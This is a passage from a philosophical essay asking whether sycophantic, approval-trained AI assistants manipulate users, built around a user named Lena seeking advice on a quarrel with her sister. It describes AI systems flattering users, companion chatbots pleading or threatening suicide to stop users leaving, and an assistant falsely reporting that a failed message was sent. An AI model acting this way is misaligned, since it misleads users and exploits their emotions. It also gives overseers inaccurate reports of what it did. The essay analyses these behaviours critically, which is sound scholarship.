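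In one version of the account, what is hidden is the influencer's intentions. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they use methods which "obscure and render deniable" what they intend. This version separates the variants of Lena's case more sharply. In variant B, the app appears to be there to help her judge the quarrel, while the developer keeps it agreeable because agreement brings users back. In variant C, the deployer has decided in advance which side the app will take. In variant A, no one has a concealed aim, so on this account there is no manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, asks how plausible the denial has to be, and to whom. The developer in variant B could truthfully say that it trains its model on what users prefer. Lena might well accept this explanation, but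 a regulator might not.

Susser and colleagues also require an intention, so it is doubtful that variant A counts as manipulation on their account either, even though the same fact is hidden from Lena as in the other variants. A separate problem is whose intention could satisfy this requirement when a training process, rather than a person, selected the reply.

### Users who notice

Some users do notice sycophantic behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people describe it on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers searched with 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. In a thematic analysis, they read posts and comments, labelled what people were describing, and grouped the 138 initial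 labels into themes. They estimated how common each theme was by counting characteristic words across the whole collection.

The most obvious sign of flattery for users was stock praise, such as being told that a routine question was brilliant. Some users tested the assistant by submitting deliberately bad business ideas, asking about work whose quality they already knew, or posing as a different person. Others put the same question to several assistants, or asked it twice with the wording tilted in opposite directions. Users who caught the assistant flattering them wrote standing instructions telling it to challenge them, learned to skip the compliments, moved to a competitor, or stopped using it for anything personal. One user who had built a project on the assistant's encouragement lost all motivation on learning that it was designed to please, a reaction very close to feeling manipulated.

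Users were much less clear about the cause. Many thought the company had made the assistant agreeable on purpose to keep people engaged. Only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned training on human feedback. This figure does not measure how many users know about such training. The keywords included everyday words such as "letter", "upset" and "conversation", so the collection probably contains much unrelated discussion. Noshin and colleagues also acknowledge that the forum's members are younger, more Western and more technically minded than the general public. And people seldom post about flattery they took for honest praise. The study shows that detection is possible and describes how people manage it, but it cannot be used to estimate how many users in Lena's position would have suspected anything.

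Suppose, though, that Lena belongs to this forum and knows that assistants flatter. This may not change the verdict on the hidden-influence account, since knowing that assistants flatter is different from recognising flattery in the reply in front of her. Several users in the study had to run an experiment to recognise it. Flattery about a person's own quarrel is especially hard to recognise because it agrees with what she already thinks. If she believes she is right, she will think the reply is correct, even when an outsider can see that it is compliant.

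### Whether a warning is enough

If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, the obvious remedy is to tell people about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test of this remedy, again with people seeking advice from an AI about conflicts with others. Participants saw no label, a label disclosing that the adviser was an AI, a label warning that it was sycophantic, or a label that also warned of the effects on relationships and well-being. Disclosing only that the adviser was an AI made no detectable difference on any measure. The warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the assistant and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

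The paper suggests that this is because a warned reader can set aside misinformation, which concerns the outside world, whereas sycophancy concerns her view of herself. The result also fits an earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but were swayed just as much.

This creates a difficulty for the hidden-influence account, which treats open influence as harmless to self-government because people can allow for influences they know about. Apparently, people often cannot allow for flattery even when they know about it. A label on Lena's app might leave her thinking less of the app but just as sure that she was right about her sister. Her situation can be described in two ways, which have very different consequences for disclosure.

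On one reading of the hidden-influence account, knowledge by itself removes manipulation. The deployer could then stop manipulating its users by adding a sentence to the screen, even if every user went on to make exactly the same decisions. Susser and colleagues write that notifying people is not enough to neutralise manipulation, and that people would have to understand who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. On the other reading, an influence remains hidden until the person can recognise its effect on her own judgment and correct for it. This reading is better because it keeps the account tied to the reason for caring about hiddenness. It implies that a general disclaimer does not remove manipulation. A more specific disclosure, placed next to the verdict and stating that the app sides with most people who ask and would probably have sided with her sister too, would come closer.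 The 2026 experiment did not test a disclosure of that kind.

Lena might read the specific disclosure, understand it, think "this is flattery, and it is working on me", and still feel surer than before, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The app then has nothing left to disclose. Susser and colleagues would say that an influence she is fully aware of does not manipulate her, though it may be an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. But it is odd to call the attempt a failure when the flattery has had exactly the effect it would have had in secret. Anyone who thinks something has still gone wrong between Lena and the app has to explain it by something other than concealment.

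### Open manipulation and good reasons

Everyday examples also suggest that manipulation need not be hidden. A child who nags a parent for ice cream hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and most people who are guilt-tripped know what the other person wants. Noggle and Klenk both argue from such cases. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to do it covertly and been found out. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is implausible for nagging, which works only because the target notices it. Klenk adds that hidden influence is not always manipulative either, since a nurse who assists at an operation affects a patient who is unaware of it, and proposes an account of manipulation based on carelessness instead.

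These examples of open manipulation don't show that hidden influence like that of Lena's app is innocent, and the app did not wear her down as a nagging child would. The examples matter more for a user who sees through the flattery, because they show that her knowing about it doesn't rule out manipulation.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a different argument against the bypassing accounts. One of his cases is a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan depends on the voters' ability to reason, because they have to infer that he shares their values and would represent them well. A defender might answer that he corrupts their reasoning by supplying a false premise. So Gorin describes someone who intends to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and, to earn your trust, gives you only sensible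 advice and sound arguments until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was true and you had good reason to trust him, yet if you later read his journal you could fairly conclude that he had been manipulating you. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care about whether a reason will work rather than whether it justifies anything, so they use good reasons when those work best.

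One might object that this man only prepared to manipulate you without actually doing it. Both characters also conceal their aims, so Gorin's cases, though strong evidence against the view that manipulation must bypass or damage reasoning, are no evidence against the view that it involves a hidden intention.

They do show that the fault can lie in how a reply's considerations were selected, which Lena's crude reply obscures. A better-written app might have given her only true and relevant considerations: her sister had hurt her, people are entitled to some distance, and a break can calm a quarrel. Because answers that dwell on the other person's good points score lower, it might have left out the two attempts to apologise, which are equally relevant. Lena could then have reasoned without error from what she was given. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the problem, and neither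 would an account of manipulation concerned only with damaged reasoning.

### Consequences for approval training

Approval training does not bypass reason in the strict sense, and under Raz's looser formula it is hard to distinguish from ordinary kindness. The hidden-influence account gives the most definite result. An assistant trained to please exerts a hidden influence on users who mistake its agreement for independent judgment, and whether this is manipulation depends on finding the required intention. Lena's vulnerability, the wish to hear that one was right, is common, but this does not help the companies, because Susser and colleagues count weaknesses that most people share as well as those of a particular person. They also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, which fits a population of users who range from trusting to thoroughly suspicious.

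Training for approval may even favour concealment without anyone intending it. Raters who recognise flattery often dislike it and mark it down. If they give higher marks to flattery that they mistake for honest judgment, optimisation will remove the gushing answers and keep the ones that sound impartial. The fawning version was dropped in much the same way in the earlier example with ten ways of agreeing. How far this happens in real systems is unknown, but it bears on how developers respond to complaints. The users on Reddit most readily noticed the praise in the opening line. A developer that removed the praise and left the tendency to take the user's side would make the product less irritating, but users would lose a clue that they should be careful.

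## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or interference with reasons

When a user recognises flattery and is swayed by it anyway, concealment does not explain what goes wrong. On the trickery account, the problem is that manipulation gets a person to adopt a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. On the reason-tracking account, manipulation makes a person respond less well to the reasons they have, or deliberately fails to help them respond well. On the pressure account, manipulation includes making a person worse off for refusing, without going as far as coercion. Lena's app put no pressure on her, but some companion apps put heavy pressure on their users.

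### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to those relevant to her decision. Her desires should match her own judgment of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals, or further away than she already is.

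Much of what the definition covers involves no lie. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. In another, which is close to Lena's case, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret would be appropriate. He can do this without saying anything false about her. An app that turned Lena's hurt into contempt for her sister would be manipulating her emotions in the same way.

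Noggle's account can also tell manipulative appeals to feeling from innocent ones, which the bypassing accounts could not do. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, is trying to move the listener towards the ideal. Noggle calls this counselling, even though it works through feeling. On this account, a counsellor's warmth is innocent if it keeps Lena listening while she thinks about her sister's apologies, and manipulative if the counsellor uses it to make her forget them, whether or not she notices.

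The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two similar views. Claudia Mills (1995) holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. The app's remark that Lena deserves people who respect her fits the first part of this definition, since it sounds like a reason for the verdict but leaves open whether her sister had been disrespectful. Noggle objects that Mills's definition misses manipulators who offer no reasons at all, such as people who sulk to get their way.

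Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that the lapse is typically against the target's self-interest, or likely to be against it in the circumstances. On Barnhill's version, it matters that Lena relied on her sister more than on anyone else. Excessive praise for a poem Lena wrote for a friend's birthday would also give her a false belief, but would probably not harm her. Barnhill's condition concerns only the target's interests, so the sister's loss would not count towards it.

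### Faulty by whose standard

Whether Lena's state of mind was faulty depends on which standard applies. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. He wants manipulation to parallel lying, in which a person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also argues that a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it. He accepts the awkward consequence that a racist who stirs up fears he sincerely thinks justified does not manipulate anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Jason Hanna (2015) prefers an objective standard, under which the state of mind must actually be faulty. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point.

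For human advisers the two standards usually give the same result, because most people who mislead others know they are doing it. In Lena's case they give different results. Nobody at the developer or the deployer has heard of her quarrel. The model produced a verdict, but if it would also have told Lena's sister that the sister was right, there is little reason to say it held a view. On the influencer's standard, it therefore seems that a flattering reply could not be manipulative if nobody behind it had an opinion, however much damage it did.

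This result is less secure than it looks, because an influencer can have a view about a practice without having one about each case. Suppose a doctor tells every patient that they are healthy without examining any of them. She has no opinion about any particular patient's heart, but she knows that her assurances are worthless and intends her patients to rely on them. She gives them confidence without evidence, which is a fault by her own standard. The developer in variant B is in a similar position because, unlike the developer in variant A, it knows from its own measurements that the model's agreement is poor evidence.

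In variant C, whether the deployer is manipulating users depends on why it told the model to take their side. It is manipulating them if it expects them to be misled and wants their subscriptions, but if it believes upset people need an ally before they can think clearly, it is counselling them, though it may be doing so badly.

The objective standard gives the same result for variants A, B and C, because the reply leaves Lena in the same state of mind. It is better to locate the fault in her confidence than in her belief that she was right. In the earlier calculation, she became 80% confident on evidence that supported only 50% or 65%, which is too much even if she was right. If the fault were in her belief, the same reply would be manipulative only towards users who were wrong, although the model did not distinguish them from users who were right.

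The objective standard also has a drawback, which is that it can count an honest mistake as manipulation. A loyal friend who sincerely misjudges the quarrel could leave Lena just as overconfident, but few people would call the friend a manipulator. The standard is useful for testing whether a model misleads its users, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of manipulation.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk raises the related question of whether a manipulator has to aim at the fault itself. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants students to eat salad. He doesn't want them to choose their lunch for a bad reason, although he may accept that they will. The developer in variant B likewise wants users to return, and would be just as pleased if they returned because the advice was good. If trickery requires wanting the error for its own sake, hardly any commercial flattery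 counts as trickery. The account is more plausible if it only requires the manipulator to aim at a state of mind that he recognises as faulty.

### Interfering with the response to reasons

Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo describe what manipulation does to a person's reasoning without listing ideals for each kind of mental state. Hanna proposes that manipulation, or at least one type of it, intentionally uses nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin wrote in 2018 that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. On one reading, an influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. A model then tracks reasons to some extent if it agrees more often with users who are right than with users who are wrong, and not at all if it agrees with both equally often. A developer can measure this without settling what anyone thinks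 of Lena's quarrel, though the measurement would not show that any failure to track reasons was deliberate.

According to Renzo's (2025) definition, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Suppose Lena's sister had been cruel to her for years, so Lena had good reason to break off contact. If Lena blocked her sister's number because the app had flattered her, rather than because of the cruelty, she would have done the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo's definition can therefore apply even when the advice turns out well.

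Gorin has also given a more detailed definition, which Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, examines. Deliberate, non-coercive influence is manipulative if any one of the following holds:

- The influencer believes the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
- The influencer believes the target has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates the influencer.
- The target's reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless leads the target to act on some other reason.
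- The influencer uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

Cohen replies that the last condition would make a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder manipulative. His objection to the conditions about motive bears more directly on commercial advice. In his example, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina if he approaches her knowing that she is interested in him, but not if she asks him whether to go. Gorin's definition does not explain why it matters who started the conversation.

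Lena started hers. By Cohen's reasoning, good advice would not be manipulative just because the company wants to keep her as a customer, any more than it would be because a counsellor charges a fee. But David's defence depends on the quality of his advice, and Lena's app gave her a verdict with almost nothing to support it.

The main objection to reason-tracking accounts is that they do not settle which reasons count. Lena had prudential reasons, which concerned her own good, and she came to regret losing her sister. She also had moral reasons, since she may have owed an answer to someone who had apologised twice. If the break had been good for Lena but unfair to her sister, the app would have served the first kind of reason and obstructed the second. The accounts also do not settle whether to count all the reasons that existed or only those Lena could have known about. If her sister had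 been ill during the quarrel and told nobody, the illness might have excused her, but no adviser could have responded to it.

In an advice service, the user's question narrows down which reasons matter. Lena asked whether she had been right to cut her sister off, which is partly a question about what she owed her sister. Advice that considered only Lena's comfort would not have answered it. Relying on the user's question doesn't provide a general theory of which reasons matter, and it helps less when a user simply asks what to do.

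### Manipulating with true statements

An adviser can interfere with someone's reasoning without saying anything false. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) begins with an example in which Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob hesitate. She thinks he would be wrong to hesitate, so she keeps the facts to herself.

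Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. The persuader is arguing for a conclusion and sincerely believes it. She knows a fact that the listener might consider important evidence against it. She deliberately omits this fact because she fears it would mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to omit it. Unlike Mills's manipulator, Anna offers reasons she thinks are good. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, who presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant and has not agreed to let her choose it.

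The conditions allow ordinary emphasis, such as putting the strongest points first, and a persuader with little space may have to leave things out. Lack of space is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations, and mentioning an awkward fact only in the small print is no defence if the purpose is to hide it. An app could have covered the sister's two apologies in a sentence, so lack of space would not excuse leaving them out.

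However, Lena's case fits Breakey's definition imperfectly. She mentioned the apologies herself, so the app kept no information from her. It drew her attention away from them, which Noggle's ideals for attention cover better. Breakey's definition applies more naturally to something she had not considered, such as the possibility that her own message contained signs that her sister had been hurt too. The definition also requires deliberate suppression, but training can remove such material without anyone deciding to hide it.

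The condition about expectations helps explain why the same omission can be innocent in one setting and not in another. People expect a salesperson to present one side, but they don't expect that from an app that offers advice on personal conflicts. In variant D, Lena asked for support and could expect a one-sided reply, though she had also said she did not want a verdict.

### Pressure, and assistants that plead

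In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between persuasion and coercion and count them as manipulation. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

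Nothing of this kind happened to Lena, who could have disagreed with her app without penalty. An assistant that begs the user to stay is a better test. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 for each app, and say goodbye at the end of each one. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental well-being, produced no such replies.

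The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, ignored the goodbye, or described holding the user back by force.

The team then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary goodbye and 0.93 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The largest effect, 3.60 messages, came from a reply in which the chatbot said only that it had one more thing to say, without pleading.

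The plea resembles the physician's disapproval because it makes leaving socially awkward. In the conversations the team examined, 54% of the people who replied to the plea did so politely. However, the statistical analysis suggested that people stayed because of curiosity or anger, not guilt or enjoyment. Curiosity played a role especially after the promise of one more thing, while anger produced short protests. Curiosity is not much of a burden to impose on someone who wants to leave. The promise fits the trickery account better, at least if the chatbot has nothing worth waiting for, so the researchers' single label covers influences that philosophers would explain in different ways.

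The plea may be trickery as well as pressure. If a company believes that its chatbot has no needs, a message that the chatbot needs the user encourages a false belief and an inappropriate feeling of obligation.

Those participants had used their chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt may matter more in a long relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed people to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Klenk uses almost the same threat, made by a husband whose wife does not want to eat his cooking, as a standard example of emotional blackmail. With only 16 participants, the study can show that such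 messages occur but not how often.

Neither study identified what caused the messages. The messages may come from training on engagement, a deployer's instructions, or the fictional characters the chatbots were playing. The results show what pressure from an assistant looks like, but they are not evidence that approval training produces it.

### Manipulation as induced mistake

Anyone who counts both trickery and pressure as manipulation has to explain what they have in common. Noggle proposed an answer in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it in a book, *Manipulation* (2025). He argues that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgment of what it would be best to do. Acting akratically is a mistake, as is adopting a faulty belief or emotion, so he concludes that manipulation is influence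 that works by inducing a mistake. For example, a user makes a mistake if she thinks she ought to go to sleep but stays up because her chatbot seems sad. Handing over a wallet at gunpoint is not a mistake, since it is the victim's best option.

Cohen doubts that successful pressure always involves a mistake. In one of his examples, a couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them does not want to take. The other calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, yet the parent gives in for a good reason. Cohen's examples seem to answer Noggle's article, but his book keeps the claim about akrasia.

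Noggle could reply that the partner who called to the children changed the other person's circumstances. In 1996 he set aside such cases, which he compared to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse. Cohen thinks this restriction conflicts with how people use the word "manipulation", and he gives another example to which it does not apply. A friend badgers an indecisive person until she shouts out the choice she would have made anyway, before the option can expire. She makes no mistake, and the friend does not change her options.

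This second example is hard to answer, and the companion-app experiment provides similar cases. Across all the tactics, about three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Someone who sends a chatbot one courteous line before closing the window has hardly acted against her better judgment. The Mistake Account would not count her as manipulated unless the plea had also given her a false belief. This problem does not affect Lena's case, because her overconfidence is an ordinary mistake.

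### Four outputs compared

The accounts can be tested on four things an app might tell Lena:

- **False praise.** It tells her that she handled the quarrel with great patience, when her own message shows that she did not.
- **One-sided support.** It tells her that her sister hurt her and that people are entitled to some distance, both of which are true.
- **Omission.** It assesses the quarrel at length without mentioning the apologies or how things might look to her sister.
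- **False report.** Lena later asks the app to send her sister a message suggesting that they talk. The message fails to send, and the app tells her it has gone. She takes the silence that follows for a refusal.

None of these outputs penalizes disagreement, so none counts as manipulation on the pressure account. Without pressure, the Mistake Account gives the same results as the trickery account. The table shows whether each output meets the conditions for manipulation other than intent.

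| Output | Trickery, by the influencer's standard | Trickery, by an objective standard | Reason-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | If the influencer thinks it undeserved | Yes | If it affects her decision |
| One-sided support | If the influencer thinks it misleading | If she gives her own grievances too much weight | If the support would come whatever the facts |
| Omission | If the influencer thinks her sister's side relevant | Yes, if it draws her attention from her sister's side | Yes, if it worsens her decision |
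| False report | If the influencer has registered the failure | Yes | Yes |

Only the false report can meet the influencer's standard even if nobody has a view about the quarrel, because a failed message, like the failed bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, leaves an error that the system can register. Cohen would still ask whether every deception is manipulation. He describes a grumpy man who falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market, only to avoid a conversation. The man has no plan for the stranger. An assistant that reports success because users reward good news is less like this man, since its false report works by securing the user's approval.

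False praise gives Lena a false belief about herself, but that belief may not affect what she does. If she had already decided to call her sister, false praise of her patience would be trickery by an objective standard, but it would not interfere with her response to any reason for calling. Barnhill would add that the praise probably did her no harm.

One-sided support is the hardest to classify, because the same two sentences can be kind or manipulative. Someone in distress may need to hear them before she can think about anything else. But Cohen points out that even sincere praise can be manipulative flattery if the person giving it does so to extract favours. The difference may not show in any single reply, but it would show if Lena told the app a version of the story in which she had plainly behaved badly and it supported her just as warmly.

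## Whether manipulation needs an intention, and whose

The accounts of manipulation compared so far mostly describe what a reply does to Lena. Many of them also require that somebody meant to do it, and a developer could build a defence on that requirement:

1. Manipulating people requires an intention to lead them astray.
2. The model has no intentions.
3. The developer intended only to make a product that people like.
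4. So nobody manipulates Lena when the model flatters her.

The defence works best in variant A, where the developer doesn't know that its model flatters. In variant C the deployer told the model to take the user's side, which is an obvious intention to examine. A critic who rejects the second premise will see the model as the manipulator. Rejecting the third points to the developer, and rejecting the first could point to either.

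### Reckless and unconscious manipulators

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that the first premise demands too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron thinks a manipulator need only intend to get another person to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. The manipulator need not be aware of this intention. Suppose someone wants a friend to join her on holiday, and tries praise, exaggeration and sulking until one works. On Baron's view, she manipulates her friend even if she never decided to mislead anybody.

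Kate Manne, also writing in 2014, describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives when she thinks they are neglecting her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Young children also pose a difficulty for the first premise, since they seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some definitions require.

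A defender of the premise can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, though her relatives would probably disagree. A more convincing reply is that Joan has a motive, even if she hides it from herself, as does a child who cries to get a biscuit. These examples show that a manipulator's intention can be unconscious or simple, but not that manipulation can occur when nobody has such a motive. The developer describes variant A as a case of that kind, where nobody has one.

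Baron's argument is harder for the developer to answer, because the developer does want its users' approval and business. Whether it is also reckless depends on what it knows, since recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk. A developer can be aware of a risk without having measured the effect.

Cohen treats intention as one of several features that make an influence more or less manipulative, none of them strictly necessary. The others are exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The app's reply in variant A has most of these features. On Cohen's view, variant A can still count as manipulation without an intention, though it is a less clear case than variant B.

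### Whether a model can manipulate

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposes a definition that makes the second premise irrelevant. It counts a model's communication as manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and does so because the model bypassed their rational deliberation, because they adopted a faulty mental state, or because the model put them under pressure. "Benefit" here means a better result on whatever the training measures, such as a higher reward. A false statement that doesn't improve that result therefore counts as an error rather than manipulation.

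Kenton and colleagues leave intention out of their definition of manipulation because it is difficult to establish whether an AI system has any. They do the same for deception, using a definition from the study of animal signals. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds in this sense because they react as if it were a wasp, which benefits the fly. Biologists can say this without asking what the fly intends. For AI systems, Kenton and colleagues add that withholding a signal can also deceive, because people expect an assistant to cooperate with them. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, also takes its definition from signalling theory. An earlier survey, *AI Deception* (2023), lists sycophancy as a form of deception but describes it as a more complex case than strategic deception, in which a system has worked out that deceiving someone will promote a goal.

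Whether Lena's misplaced confidence benefits the model, as the definition requires, depends on whose feedback the developer uses. Training rewards the model for approval, not for Lena's decision to block her sister's number. If Lena clicks thumbs-up and the developer uses her click in the next round of training, her confidence does benefit the model. But if the developer trained only on feedback from paid raters, the model received its reward before Lena opened the app, and her reaction adds nothing. Read literally, the definition would then cover manipulation of the raters but not of Lena, although the same tendency affected them both. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing benefit to mean progress towards a goal inferred from the model's later behaviour. The definition can then cover Lena, but this reintroduces some of the uncertainty about a model's goals that the definition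 was supposed to avoid.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They divide the problem into four questions:

- **Incentive:** does influencing people in this way increase the system's reward during training?
- **Intent:** can one understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective?
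- **Covertness:** how far are people unaware of the way it is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave them worse off?

They answer the first question fairly confidently for approval training. Without constraints on its behaviour, a model trained on human feedback probably has an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including manipulation. One possible result they mention is that assistants sound authoritative even when wrong, because the tone misleads raters. The training's time horizon also matters, because a model rewarded for single replies has less opportunity to change people than one rewarded for keeping them as users over many conversations.

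Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account of manipulation to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system may never act on an incentive, for example because its training was too short for it to discover the behaviour. Without the intent condition, a system that produced one covert and harmful reply while trying things at random would count as a manipulator. The account makes no claim about whether such systems have minds.

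Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, modelled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Lena's model had an alternative, which was to raise doubts. It is much harder to establish whether it foresaw anything about her confidence. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who would reward it, was certainly not acting at random. But a habit of responding to certain cues could produce the same pattern without any foresight. The second premise is therefore uncertain if "intention" has this technical sense, and probably safe to accept for now if the word has its ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues add that their discussion of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of their responsibility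 to make it safe.

A middle position is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this idea to Jessica Pepp and colleagues, and reports that Sven Nyholm prefers the term "manipulation-like" influences. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues explain why deleting intention from the definition is not enough. In their example, another person's influence suddenly fills a man named Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. They want to revise the intention-free view so that it covers algorithms but not Daniel's case.

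One obvious difference between the two is that Daniel's desire was an accident, whereas Lena's app agrees with her because training rewarded agreement. Nyholm's wording is more cautious, but it changes little for Lena, who would be just as badly misled by something "manipulation-like". The wording mainly affects whether she can accuse anybody.

### Means and side effects

The third premise is that the developer intended only a product people like. Aiming for a high rating does differ from aiming for the false belief that produces it, but the premise is false if the developer uses that belief to get the rating. It may hold if the belief is only a side effect.

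A false belief can be a means even if nobody wants it for its own sake. Klenk (2024) observes in *Rethinking Manipulation* that fraudsters rarely deceive for the sake of deceiving, because they care about the money. The victim's false belief is still a means, because the fraudsters get the money through it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a way to make this precise, called a causal influence diagram. It shows a system's decisions, the things they affect and the system's reward as points joined by arrows. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. An agreeable reply could earn approval by two paths. In one, it makes people overconfident that they were in the right, and they rate it highly because they take it for an honest judgment. In the other, they rate it highly just because it is pleasant to read, and their overconfidence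 is a by-product that doesn't affect the rating.

In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the path is clear. Users approved of the false confirmations because they believed they had a booking. For advice about quarrels, a developer could look for the path by experiment. Suppose one group of raters knows nothing about how the model treats other people, and prefers the agreeing answer 60% of the time, as in the worked example. A second group first learns that the model agrees with most people who are in the wrong, and takes this into account. Three invented results show what the developer could learn:

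- If the second group also prefers agreement 60% of the time, people like hearing it whatever it is worth. Their overconfidence is then a side effect.
- If the second group prefers agreement only 45% of the time, the training that raised agreement from 10% to 86% would instead cut it to about 1.5%. The whole increase depended on the raters' mistake.
- If the figure is 55%, training would raise agreement to about 45%. The mistake would then account for a little over half of the increase.

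The evidence on this is indirect. Reddit users who caught their assistant flattering them often complained or switched to another, which suggests flattery loses some of its appeal when people recognise it. The experiment would also be hard to run well, because flattery often still influences people after a warning.

Even a clear result would not settle the third premise, because something can help cause an outcome without being part of anyone's plan. The fly's stripes protect it through the birds' mistake, but nobody planned the stripes. Similarly, in variant A the raters' overconfidence may cause the high scores although nobody at the developer has thought of it. The third premise can then be true even if the high scores are due entirely to false beliefs. In variant B, the developer keeps the tendency in order to bring users back. If they come back because they mistake agreement for honest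 judgment, the developer's plan depends on their mistake.

### Indifference in place of intention

Michael Klenk's indifference account drops the intention to mislead and asks why the influencer chose this way of influencing people. In the 2021 article that rejected the hidden-influence account, Klenk gives two conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient for someone to act manipulatively:

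- The manipulator aims for another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns revealing reasons, which is different from caring whether the person has any. A parent may be sure that a small child has good reason to wear a coat, and still say whatever gets the coat on fastest. That parent meets both conditions. Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence but later changed the word to "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully. They are indifferent to whether their method helps the other person see reasons.

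To test for indifference, we can ask whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful. If the designers would have sent the reminders anyway, because they increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. (The article prints "no" as the incriminating answer, but the definition requires "yes".) Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A reply written to show Lena her reasons would have discussed her sister's apologies, so the difference is evidence of indifference.

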